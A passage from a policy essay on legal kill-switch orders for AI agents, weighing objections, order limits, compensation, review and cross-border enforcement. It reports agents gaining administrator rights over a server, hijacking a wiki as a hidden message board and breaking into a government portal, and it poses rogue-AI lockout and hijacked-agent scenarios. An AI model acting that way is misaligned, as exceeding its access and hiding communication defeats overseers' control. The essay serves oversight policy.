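The danger grows if a switch becomes central or automatic. A forged order that worked at every cloud company could do more damage than most agents. Chips that need regular permission to keep working carry the same risk. A 2024 proposal for such chips, described on Slashdot, acknowledged that criminals might target the mechanism. It suggested requiring several parties to approve risky training runs, as the locks on nuclear weapons do. A shutdown order could likewise require confirmation from two people at the authority and one at the company. They could confirm it in minutes,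 and an attacker would have to deceive all three.

The second objection is that a halt may disrupt vital services. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock people out. It dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that makes for bad policy. The part about servers has been less far-fetched since July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over one of the company's servers. A switch on a server that the AI controls would be useless, which is a reason to put it elsewhere.

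The more realistic danger is that officials stop too much. If a hospital uses the same model as the hijacked copies, shutting the model down could delay patients' treatment, whereas suspending only the travel agency's account would not. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It also mentions gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would suit the hospital well if it had already tested that version.

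The third objection, and the one recent events support most, is that governments may use the power against critics or rivals. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company. Federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction and, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter, rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court had struck down the blacklisting by September.

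After the June directive, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a related concern about free speech. People use models to write, argue and look things up, so a government that can withdraw a model can also make itself harder to criticise.

However, refusing to pass a law would not remove this danger, because a government without one can use export controls instead, as it did in June. A law would protect companies better than they are protected now if it limited such existing powers as well as creating a new one.

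### Limits on an emergency order

Rules on when a shutdown order is allowed, how long it lasts and who pays for mistakes can reduce most of these objections, but not remove them.

The conditions for ordering a shutdown should be narrow. An authority should have to name the agents or accounts, the harm it expects and the evidence, and explain why a smaller measure wouldn't be enough. Serious and imminent harm is a better test than the Kill Switch Act's reference to any unintended goal, or the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft, which might exclude an attack on one city's water.

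Whether an authority should halt agents before a court rules depends on what waiting would cost. Suppose hijacked copies of an agent do $5 million of damage an hour, and halting them costs legitimate users $1 million an hour. The authority could act after four hours and a court after 48. Acting first would halt the agents for 44 more hours, costing users $44 million whether or not the alarm is genuine. If it is genuine, the early halt would prevent $220 million of damage. So the early halt is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 44 ÷ 220, or one in five.

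A more precise halt lowers that threshold, so officials can act on weaker evidence if they are able to stop a few agents without stopping them all. If the authority suspends only the agency's account, and this costs legitimate users $100,000 an hour, a chance of one in 50 is enough.

Review must then follow quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the halt continues in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the official who gave the order conducts the first review, and the order has no expiry date. It would be safer if the order lapsed unless the authority showed again that it was needed, as Perez suggests. For example, it could last 72 hours, and only a court could extend it.

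The Act has no provision on compensation. If the alarm was false, companies and customers who did nothing wrong bear the $44 million cost. If the authority had to pay from its own budget, it would wait too often, because with an even chance of a false alarm it could expect to pay $22 million for acting and nothing for waiting. Compensation should come from general public funds, and the government should be able to recover it from anyone whose carelessness caused the alarm.

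Compensation deals only with wrongful halts. Unless officials must answer for failing to halt an agent that should have been stopped, doing nothing will usually be the safest choice for their careers. The law could require them to record why they rejected a credible warning, and require an independent body to investigate any serious harm that followed.

The order should also set out how the agents may restart and who must certify that restarting is safe. No statute required the staged return of Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI decided by itself to resume its tests in July. Before the travel agency's copies run again, someone outside the agency should confirm that it has replaced the stolen passwords, removed the hidden instructions and accounted for every copy. If the 15 copies on private computers make a full count impossible, the agency could start a new agent with new credentials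 and leave the old ones blocked.

### Agents in other countries

A country's shutdown order is weaker when agents cross borders. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a hidden message board and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. German and Australian officials could protect these systems, but the agents ran on OpenAI's machines, so stopping them required help from the company or American authorities.

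If the travel agency's second cloud company is in Brazil, an American order might stop the developer's model and the 60 programs on the first company's servers, but the 25 programs in Brazil would keep running and could switch to another model. The United States could pressure the Brazilian company if that company had American offices or customers, but would otherwise have to ask Brazil's government for help.

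Shutdown orders can also reach too far, as in June, when one cut off users around the world who had no say in the decision. CyberScoop warns that a mandatory kill switch would make foreign governments reluctant to run American agents and reinforce European fears of dependence. A duty to warn other governments and include affected foreign users in the review would reduce this concern, but it would not satisfy a government that doesn't want its hospitals to depend on an official in Washington at all.

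*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A single world authority with the power to shut agents down seems unrealistic, and it would have the widest reach and the least accountability. A network of national contact points is more plausible. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires each member country to have one that is available around the clock, mainly to preserve evidence and help investigators. Governments could have similar offices pass on requests to halt agents.

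The United States and China have taken a first step. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. One country could use the channel to tell the other that an attack came from runaway agents and not from its military, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the channel can only carry warnings and requests, and the country that receives one still needs the legal power and technical means to act on it.

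A request to the developer would not stop agents that run on downloadable models, and several of the most capable of these models are Chinese. If the 15 private computers were running a Chinese model, China's government could do no more to stop the agents than America's could, unless the computers were in China. The most useful agreement between countries would therefore cover hosts. Each country could promise to check a properly documented request within a few hours and halt the agents on servers in its territory, whoever made the model.
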